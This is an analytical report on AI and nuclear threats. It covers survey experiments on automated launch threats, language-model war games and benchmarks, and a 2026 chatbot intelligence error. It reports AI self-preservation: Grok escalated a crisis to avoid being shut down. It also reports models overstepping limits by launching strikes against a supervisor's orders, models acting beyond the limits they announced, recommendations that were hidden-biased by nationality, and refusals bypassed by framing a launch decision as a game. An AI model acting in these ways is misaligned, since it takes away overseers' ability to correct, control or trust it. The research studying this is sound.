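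Making Putin's threat explicit also had more effect on MPs than automating it. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated threat increased their opposition to crossing the line by 0.56 points, and the explicit threat under human control increased it by 0.39. A leader could therefore get about 70 percent of the effect by making the threat explicit, without letting a computer launch anything.

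Setting the surveys side by side shows how uneven the results are.

| Survey | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not clearly |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | Not clearly | Yes |

Schwartz and Horowitz started from the theory that automation makes a threat more believable because the leader can no longer back out, and that people comply because they believe it. Only the 2023 survey found both effects, and even there, belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of the increase in compliance. If MPs complied without finding the threat more believable, something else must have influenced them.

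### Why comply if the machine might fire anyway?

Fear of an accident might explain this. In the 2023 survey, automation added more than 13 points to people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO respected the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help the threatening state, because a target worried about escalation may back down.

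But fear of an accident is a reason to comply only if complying makes the accident less likely. As in the earlier brinkmanship example, the incentive to comply depends on the gap between *p*, the chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line, and *r*, the chance of one if it doesn't. Automation increased the public's estimate of *p* by about 12 points and their estimate of *r* by about 13, so on average they didn't think complying would protect them any more if a machine controlled the launch than if Putin did.

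The same is true of the MPs. With Putin in control, their average answers imply that respecting the line would reduce the chance of a nuclear strike from 38.5 to 26.3 percent, a difference of 12.2 points. With a computer in control, the difference was 10.9 points. If anything, the automated threat gave them slightly less reason to comply, though a gap this small probably means nothing. Under either threat, MPs saw at least a one-in-four chance of a mistaken nuclear strike even if NATO did what Putin asked.

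Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations for the MPs' answers. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Faced with an uncertain risk of catastrophe, some may have preferred to back down as a precaution. However, the risk of an accident would be uncertain too, so backing down was not obviously the safe choice.

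The other explanation is political. An MP who had promised to defend Estonia could more easily explain a change of mind to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to another threat from Putin. This fits the numbers better, because it doesn't require the MP to think nuclear war has become more likely. MPs may also have thought that backing down would end the crisis sooner and get the machine switched off, reducing the risk of an accident over the following weeks. The surveys didn't include questions about either possibility.

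### The cost to the threatening state

A threat can succeed in a crisis but harm the state that made it in the long run. In the 2023 survey, explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous than the ambiguous threat did. They also made people more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Even if a threat worked for a few weeks, Russia might face a better-armed Britain over the following years.

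Automating the threat didn't clearly increase the backlash against Russia. People who read the automated threat were no more likely to favor extra military spending than those who read the human-controlled one. Schwartz and Horowitz think opinions of Russia may have been so bad after any nuclear threat that they could hardly get worse. A leader who has decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore expect automating it to do little further political damage abroad. There would still be a danger of accidental launch, and Russia would suffer from any retaliation.

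The timing could also tempt a leader who is losing a war, because military spending takes years to produce new weapons and such a leader may care mostly about the next few days.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments that expect such threats might announce in advance that they won't give in, which would make it embarrassing to back down later. But if Russia has automated its launch and Britain has publicly committed to ignoring the threat, neither has an easy way to avoid disaster.

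### Limits of the surveys

The surveys recorded what people said they would support in a hypothetical war. In a real crisis, MPs would get advice from officials and allies, pressure from their parties, and messages from frightened voters. Most would have no direct part in the decision, which the prime minister and a few colleagues would make. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that public opinion still matters because it limits what leaders can do. They cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it.

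Surveying MPs was nevertheless a strength. In most experiments politicians respond much like the public, but researchers have found unusually large differences on nuclear questions. The MPs in this survey put the chance of nuclear use at about 40 percent, while most of the public thought it more likely than not. Surveying only the public would have exaggerated how believable an automated threat is to the people who might have to respond to it.

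MPs also read the human-controlled and automated threats one after the other, which makes the difference between them easy to notice. A prime minister would face only one of these threats and might pay more attention to the danger to British cities than to whether a person or a computer would order the launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz say the scenario could involve either deterrence or compellence. Putin wants to stop NATO from doing something it hasn't yet done, which is deterrence. But NATO has already promised to defend Estonia, so he is also trying to make it abandon an existing policy, which is compellence.

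In practice, the threat is much closer to deterrence. NATO can comply by doing nothing, which requires no deadline. Russia can use radar and satellites to watch for missile launches and aircraft, whereas Colossus had a much harder time checking that technicians weren't sabotaging its missiles. We therefore learn little from the surveys about whether people would obey a machine that ordered them to act, and nothing about whether they would keep obeying as its demands grew. War games, played by people or language models, are better suited to studying how a crisis develops over several rounds.

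Putin's rule would also leave gaps. It covers missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could send troops or artillery without triggering the machine. A human leader can be vague about what would provoke a response, but anyone who announces an automated rule also reveals what it doesn't cover. In the 2023 survey, explicit threats also discouraged other kinds of military help, but a government with time to study the rule might be bolder.

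### Proving that the machine is switched on

Convincing the target that the system is on may be the hardest part of an automated threat, and the surveys did not test it. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would have to decide for itself whether the threatening state was bluffing.

The threatening state would have to convince its target that the system exists and works, that it is switched on during the crisis, and that the leader would be unable, or at least very unlikely, to switch it off after the target defies the threat. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

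Russia's Perimeter system shows how hard this is. American intelligence apparently missed the meaning of its 1984 rehearsal. The Russian purchasing documents reported in 2026 revealed a large construction project, but not whether the automatic mode was on, and a leader could switch it on or off in minutes.

To help with the first problem, a state could invite foreign observers to watch a simulated attack trigger the launch of an unarmed missile. They would learn that the equipment could launch a missile without a person's involvement, but engineers could change the software as soon as the observers left.

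Schwartz and Horowitz note that the target government could use human sources or intercepted messages to judge whether a claim of automation is true. Officers who had really lost control of their missiles would probably talk about it. But a bluffing state could stage such conversations, and even a good source might not know about a hidden off switch.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a leader's claim that an automated launch system is on is more credible if the leader is losing a war and has little left to lose, or runs an authoritarian government known to distrust its own military. A leader who distrusts the military might prefer a computer to officers who could refuse an order. Recent progress in AI also makes the technology itself more believable, though none of this proves that a system is on.

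The surveys presented the system as confirmed, so they didn't test how much doubt would weaken the threat, but a little arithmetic gives a sense of it. In the 2023 survey, automation increased the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points. If people took the confirmation at face value, then someone who thought there was a chance *b* that the system was real should raise their estimate by

*b* × 12.3 points.

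At 50 percent belief, that is about 6 points. At 20 percent, it is about 2.5.

In the earlier example of a first strike, even a 5 percent chance that the machine was real could deter the attacker, because the attacker expected almost no retaliation from people. The British respondents already thought that Putin might well use a nuclear weapon himself, so automation added much less to the threat. A doubtful claim of automation is therefore most useful when nobody believes a leader's own threats.

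To believe the threat, NATO must think that Putin couldn't cancel the launch after NATO crossed the line. But if no one can switch the system off, NATO has less assurance that complying will keep it safe, because a flock of birds or a training flight could still trigger a launch. Putin could announce that the system would shut itself down after two weeks, but NATO would have to believe that too, and might wait out the two weeks.

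A false claim could also go undetected for a long time, because the only sure way to expose it is to cross the line and see whether a missile launches. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a leader caught bluffing would have trouble making such threats again, while one who had told the truth would find it easier. People believed Colossus after it destroyed a town. If a government did the same to a nuclear-armed alliance to prove that its machine was real, the retaliation might destroy that government.

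## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the leaders or advisers of nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. The models often escalated and rarely backed down when threatened, but their behavior depended heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the instructions. GPT-5.2, which was tested in three of these experiments, chose a nuclear launch in every English-language run of one and almost never in another.

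Researchers run these tests mainly because armed forces have begun to use language models for analysis, and a model's advice could influence the people who control nuclear weapons. Few people propose giving a model control of the weapons.

### The first war games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues started this line of research in 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In that study, as Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, one language model played eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from a list of 27 actions that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat-70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base). All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

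GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model tested without training from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This suggests that such training makes models more restrained, though a single model without it is weak evidence.

In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, the same team cites an earlier finding that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with similar results. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

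### Payne's crisis game

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer and more detailed game for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

The two sides were invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army and a leader known for taking risks. Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a race for scarce minerals and a crisis in which each side expected the other to strike first.

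On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. The game ended when one side led by five points.

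Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signals (125 or more) | Limited nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat against cities (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1000) |
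|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of games, which Payne describes as near-universal nuclear use. The true rate of nuclear use may be somewhat lower, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited nuclear strike on the list, so a model could pass 450 without firing anything. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

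Even so, the models treated small nuclear strikes as an ordinary way to apply pressure, though they mostly stopped short of destroying cities. Human leaders, by contrast, have used no nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

### One game, turn by turn

The game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lasted only seven turns. One copy led a rising power that was challenging an older, declining one. In the prompt, Payne told the challenger that the opportunity might not come again, and told the declining power that backing down would bring challenges all over the world.

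On turn 1, the challenger chose to act boldly despite its weaker conventional forces. The declining power opened with a move it considered moderate, hoping to leave the challenger unsure what it would do next. By turn 2, the challenger had made some progress and wanted to keep its momentum while "carefully managing the escalation ladder."

The progress didn't last. The crisis became nuclear on turn 4, and by turn 5 the challenger was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It reasoned that it couldn't win a conventional war and turned to nuclear signals. On the same turn, the declining power noted that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral but chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

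On turn 6, the challenger wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened to destroy the declining power's major cities unless it surrendered. The challenger repeated the threat on turn 7, when the declining power made a much weaker nuclear threat against military forces. The two moves were 500 points apart on Payne's scale, and the challenger won the game.

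The declining power lost without surrendering or agreeing to anything, because the scoring gave territory to whichever side made the more extreme move. In a real crisis, a threat changes who holds territory only if the other side gives way or an army takes the land.

Under another rule that affected the outcome, a threat against cities counted for only 350 points until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The declining power's weaker threat on turn 7 also counted for 350. Without the nuclear strikes on turn 5, the two final moves would have counted equally, and the challenger would probably have gained little from its threat.

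### Threats that nobody obeyed

Payne examined how opponents responded on the turn after each of 268 nuclear-level moves. They de-escalated after only 25 percent of these moves, and after 18 percent of those at the level of nuclear use or above. A separate count of these stronger moves in an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 percent. Opponents de-escalated about as often after explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that") as after nuclear moves in general, doing so in 77 of 285 cases, or 27 percent.

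The models de-escalated only by choosing less aggressive actions. Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves.

Judging whether nuclear threats can compel a language model requires comparing the 25 percent figure with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. If that rate was also 25 percent, the threats made no difference, but if it was only 10 percent, they worked fairly well.

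The rules also discouraged concessions. A side that conceded something would normally lose territory, and it earned nothing for avoiding a war. This scoring is a simpler explanation for the models' refusals than the two Payne suggests, which are that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Several prompts also included a warning that the models would lose their allies or their global standing if they backed down, so a model that followed its instructions had plenty of reasons to refuse.

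The models also gave each other little assurance. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. But at middle levels of escalation, including the first nuclear levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. An opponent could reasonably have taken Claude's threats seriously but would have had little reason to trust the limits it announced.

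### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover," so it chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

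A deadline gives a losing player two reasons to take a risk. Waiting means certain defeat, and the opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate. A real war doesn't end on turn 15, so a country that fired a nuclear weapon to win a mining dispute would still face its enemy afterward.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Some of these scenarios had much more alarming prompts, including one with a warning that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction" and another with the statement that "all options must be considered." These prompts may have caused some of the change that Payne attributes to the deadlines.

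Full nuclear war occurred in three games, all played with a deadline between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini chose it in one, on turn 4 of the scenario about a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser move, a final nuclear warning in one game and tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 ordered those tactical strikes on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. On turn 18, it had made a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19, it announced nuclear strikes, described them as "strictly limited" to military targets, and carried them out. Gemini had taken the earlier restraint as evidence that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and its prediction of another conventional attack would have been badly wrong even without the accident.

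Accidents were common because the models made so many nuclear-level moves. If each carries a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in ten moves is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Payne counted accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that a move was unintended, but none ever did, and the opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate attacks. A real government could also keep quiet about an accident, but it would have a strong reason to explain it if the alternative was a nuclear war nobody wanted.

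### One question at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to advise a real country on a single decision, with no opponent or score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

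In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM-4.7 most often, in 23 percent. The other six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use a nuclear weapon, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 percent of its answers.

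The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once, so two officials asking it the same question could get very different advice.

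A model can answer consistently and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers but chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option in an average of 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be sensible. For example, the models sometimes mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

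The team also added sentences to some prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased the rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. They had no clear effect on the other five models.

### Asking in Japanese

Even the language a model reasons in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) placed nine models in the last round of a ten-round contest between two countries over a fictional resource. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the other country and guarantee victory. The prompt stated that the leaders of the model's country expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or morality.

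In a scenario where its country was already winning easily and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. The language made little difference when its country was losing and could win only by launching. It then launched in 97 percent of runs in English and 90 percent in Japanese.

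Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more, using the easy-win scenario and telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to think in.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Runs that ended in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Reasoning in Japanese had the larger effect. Claude's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs or millions of lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, because the language has many everyday words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombings. This is plausible, but Touchent couldn't inspect the training data, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

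Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches. In the easy-win scenario, it also reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 13 percent. But GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash launched in most runs in every language. Switching from English to French raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate to 100 percent.

More worryingly, the table also shows that a harmless-looking instruction to reason carefully raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate. The model launched in 40 percent of English runs with the original prompt, but in 93 percent once Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English.

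### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so it shows how much the setup matters.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with a real country to advise | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against another nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game with a known last turn | 100% of games |
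| Touchent, in English | The last round against an opponent that can't retaliate | 100% of runs |

These percentages measure different things, and Payne's include threats against cities. Longer games also give a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. Over that many turns, a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 20 percent of games, which is still far below 100 percent.

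Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the rewards each simulation offered. Touchent's rules guaranteed victory to a model that launched, and Payne's awarded territory for escalating, but Jensen and colleagues gave the models nothing to win.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found more direct evidence of this in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave Red extra nuclear weapons. But when Red received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

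In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the texts that models learn from. They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve but contain much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that enemies will believe their threats. A model that learned from these sources might take the exaggeration literally.

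Training texts may explain why models argue for escalation so readily, but they can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in each experiment, since every experiment used the same version with the same training. Differences in the goals and rules explain that variation better, though League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, changing only the goals and the way it chooses moves.

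Role-play may also contribute. Payne told one side that its leader was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that behaved this way could have been playing its part. But each model kept much of its own style whichever side it played, so the roles can't explain everything. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a non-nuclear dispute over Greenland. All eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, escalated more after a prompt that emphasized coercion.

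Fixed lists of options may keep models from giving more moderate answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to propose a mixture of listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, rather than a completely different strategy. In arms control, though, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, mostly to propose cooperation under certain conditions.

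*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports AI simulations in which nuclear use usually remained limited and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

### Ways to reduce escalation

Instructions can make a model less aggressive as well as more. Elbaum and Panter ran a simplified form of the war game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for peaceful moves to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times.

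| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Much less randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| A summary of research on escalation | Between 5 and 6 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The researchers reduced randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Their most effective method, which was simpler, was to instruct the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. With that instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in any of the ten runs.

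Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one scenario is limited evidence for that conclusion. Nuclear actions were already rare without any change, at 0.08 per country per run. The model still escalated over the 14 days with either of the two best methods, though about 40 percent less. The scores also don't measure whether a country achieved its goals, so a player that gave up could have scored very well.

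These methods also depend on users who want restraint. A government that hoped to frighten an enemy could just as easily instruct the model to show resolve. Reducing randomness would make a model's answers more predictable, but if its most likely answer were a nuclear threat, it would make that threat nearly every time.

### Models released since mid-2026

The language models in Payne's game were out of date by the end of the year. In November, Fitoussi (2026) ran informal tests for *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* that included Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and models from the GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi families.

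In one test, each model led a country that could annihilate its opponent. Fitoussi set the points so that striking was always the better choice for either side, although both would do much worse if both struck than if neither did. The Mistral model struck even when its opponent was calm and had made no threat. This fits earlier evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when the scoring rewards it, but a careful leader should still have treated a calm opponent differently from a hostile one.

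Another test involved a non-nuclear strike that would save 1,000 of the model's own civilians and kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It never gave nationality as a reason. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of this pattern, and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show it.

That result matters for keeping a human in the loop. Officers who read Claude's argument for a single strike would see a reasonable case about proportionality and self-defense. They would have to compare many answers to prompts that differed only in nationality to discover that nationality was affecting the recommendation.

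Fitoussi also asked each model to manage a minor naval incident on behalf of a government. All five chose a diplomatic protest every time. Fitoussi then added that if the AI de-escalated again, parliament would shut it down that night and replace it with equally competent diplomats. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, although this raised the risk of war to 10 percent. It still escalated when the risk was 60 percent. The other models almost always still de-escalated.

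This was one invented scenario, and escalation meant sanctions and mobilization, not a missile launch. But Grok risked a war to gain protection from shutdown, which is one of the things a machine like Colossus would need. An AI that behaved this way while controlling real weapons would be most dangerous when people tried to take the weapons away.

### From a game to real weapons

These experiments can't show how often a language model would fire real missiles. The models wrote responses while playing a leader or advising one, and none of them controlled a weapon. A government that connected a model to its arsenal would also give it different instructions, classified data and specialized software. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately instead of relying on results from the basic model.

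A model may also behave differently when it treats a situation as real. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They took part once Touchent described the decision as a move in an academic board game. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how willing these models are to recommend a real attack. But the refusals offer little protection if a user can get around them by calling a real decision a game.

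The experiments provide even less evidence about whether people would obey a machine. In Payne's game, language models both made and received the threats. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models, not on the human judgment that shapes a real crisis. A model can ignore a threat against its cities without putting any family at risk, whereas the British respondents were thinking about their own country.

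The results are more useful for judging whether a language model would make a good automatic launch system. Automation is supposed to make a threat credible by removing doubt about the response. A model that gives the same answer all five times to fewer than half of the prompts adds doubt. An adversary couldn't be sure that an attack would bring retaliation, or that good behavior would prevent a launch.

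Small chances of error also add up quickly when a machine makes decisions around the clock. Suppose a language model reviewed the situation every hour during a week-long crisis and had a 1 percent chance of ordering a launch each time, even if the other side did nothing wrong. If each decision were independent, the chance of at least one launch that week would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸ ≈ 82%.

Given those odds, the other side would have little reason to comply and a strong reason to destroy the system first. Turning off the randomness would help when the same question is repeated word for word, but a real crisis never presents the same facts twice, and these models can answer differently when the country, the language or a sentence of the prompt changes. A simple circuit like the one described for Perimeter's automatic mode could still start a war by mistake, but its designers could at least state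 in advance which signals would make it launch.

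## AI in nuclear command today, and the Chinese ship of 2026

The United States uses AI in parts of its nuclear command system, mainly to process data from sensors. There is no public evidence that any country lets AI decide on a launch, but AI can influence what leaders believe about an enemy. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, even though the people involved had full authority over the operation.

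### What the United States uses AI for

The term AI covers different kinds of software. In the oldest kind, programmers write the rules by hand, such as "if a satellite and a radar both detect a missile, raise the alert." In machine learning, the software finds patterns in data. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text or images.

After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine early-warning data from several command centers. If rule-based systems count as AI, SAGE was arguably using AI in the 1950s. The federation thought the military was probably also exploring machine learning for nuclear command, but said it was unclear whether anyone was considering generative AI.

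The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a later meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes eight areas where AI could enter nuclear systems. The table covers the areas closest to a launch decision, and cybersecurity.

| Use | What AI could do | Status in the United States | Risk, according to the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
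| Maintenance | Predict which equipment will fail | Possibly in use | Low |
| Cybersecurity | Find weaknesses before an enemy does | Recommended | Low |
| Early warning | Combine and sort sensor data | In use, at least with rule-based software | Low for simple software, higher for generative AI |
| Communications | Verify messages and reroute them around damage | Strategic Command has shown interest | Depends on the design |
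| War planning | Draft plans and select targets | Unclear | High |
| Advice during a crisis | Interpret the enemy's behavior and suggest responses | Unclear | Very high |
| Launch authority | Order a strike | Excluded by policy | Unacceptable |

Strategic Command's public comments about AI are fairly general. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command at the time of the 2025 workshop, saw potential value in AI for secure communications. The command has good reasons to keep the details secret, but as a result outsiders can list plausible uses without knowing which ones are real.

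Old equipment has slowed the spread of AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that much of the American command system was too outdated to run modern AI. That is changing, because the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade to operate, maintain and modernize its nuclear forces, and new communications and computers are a major part of the plan. Some proposals would use commercial systems in the new command network.

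The Federation of American Scientists also warns of "function creep." Suppose technicians install a program that flags strange radar readings so that they can repair faulty equipment. A few years later, a warning officer starts using the same flags to judge whether a missile track is real. A mistake that once wasted a technician's time could now contribute to a false alarm. To prevent this, the federation proposes that moving any AI tool to a more sensitive job should require new tests and new approval.

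AI could also enter nuclear command without anyone proposing it, as ordinary software comes to depend on it for basic functions. Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no official American guidance for judging where AI belonged in nuclear command, or whether a simpler change would work just as well.

### What outsiders know about China and Russia

China has published very little about AI in its nuclear forces. Specialists at the 2025 workshop thought its military was moving toward what it calls "intelligent warfare," with more connected systems and an increasingly centralized command. Their assessment covers the armed forces in general, and doesn't show what software, if any, China uses to interpret nuclear warnings. They also pointed out that Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands, so he would personally have to be willing to trust a machine's judgment.

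China has a motive to automate its nuclear command. It relies partly on missiles carried by mobile launchers, which survive an attack by being hard to find. American AI that could find them in satellite images would threaten China's ability to retaliate, and a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has more reason to launch early. AI could therefore make a nuclear launch more likely even if neither country used it in nuclear command. China might also use AI to hide its launchers better, by predicting when and where American sensors will be pointed.

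The evidence about Russia mostly concerns automation rather than AI. Perimeter's reported automatic mode could run on simple circuits, so it isn't evidence that Russia uses machine learning to assess warnings.

Each side may fill these gaps by assuming the worst. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes. A government might even believe that its rival has connected early-warning sensors directly to missiles, and that belief could tempt the government to strike first even if it were false.

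### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning to intercept the ship, according to a CNN story published on September 18 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

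The fullest retelling is probably Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the American military's commando forces, received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst put it into a chatbot, and the mistake then passed through several stages.

| Stage | What happened | Why the error survived or didn't |
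|---|---|---|
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo | The analyst didn't notice |
| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports | The finished report looked like any other |
| Circulation | Commanders received the report and treated it as accurate | They apparently didn't know that its conclusion came from a chatbot |
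| Preparation | Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board | Planning had begun before anyone checked the evidence |
| Check | Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence | They discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation |

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

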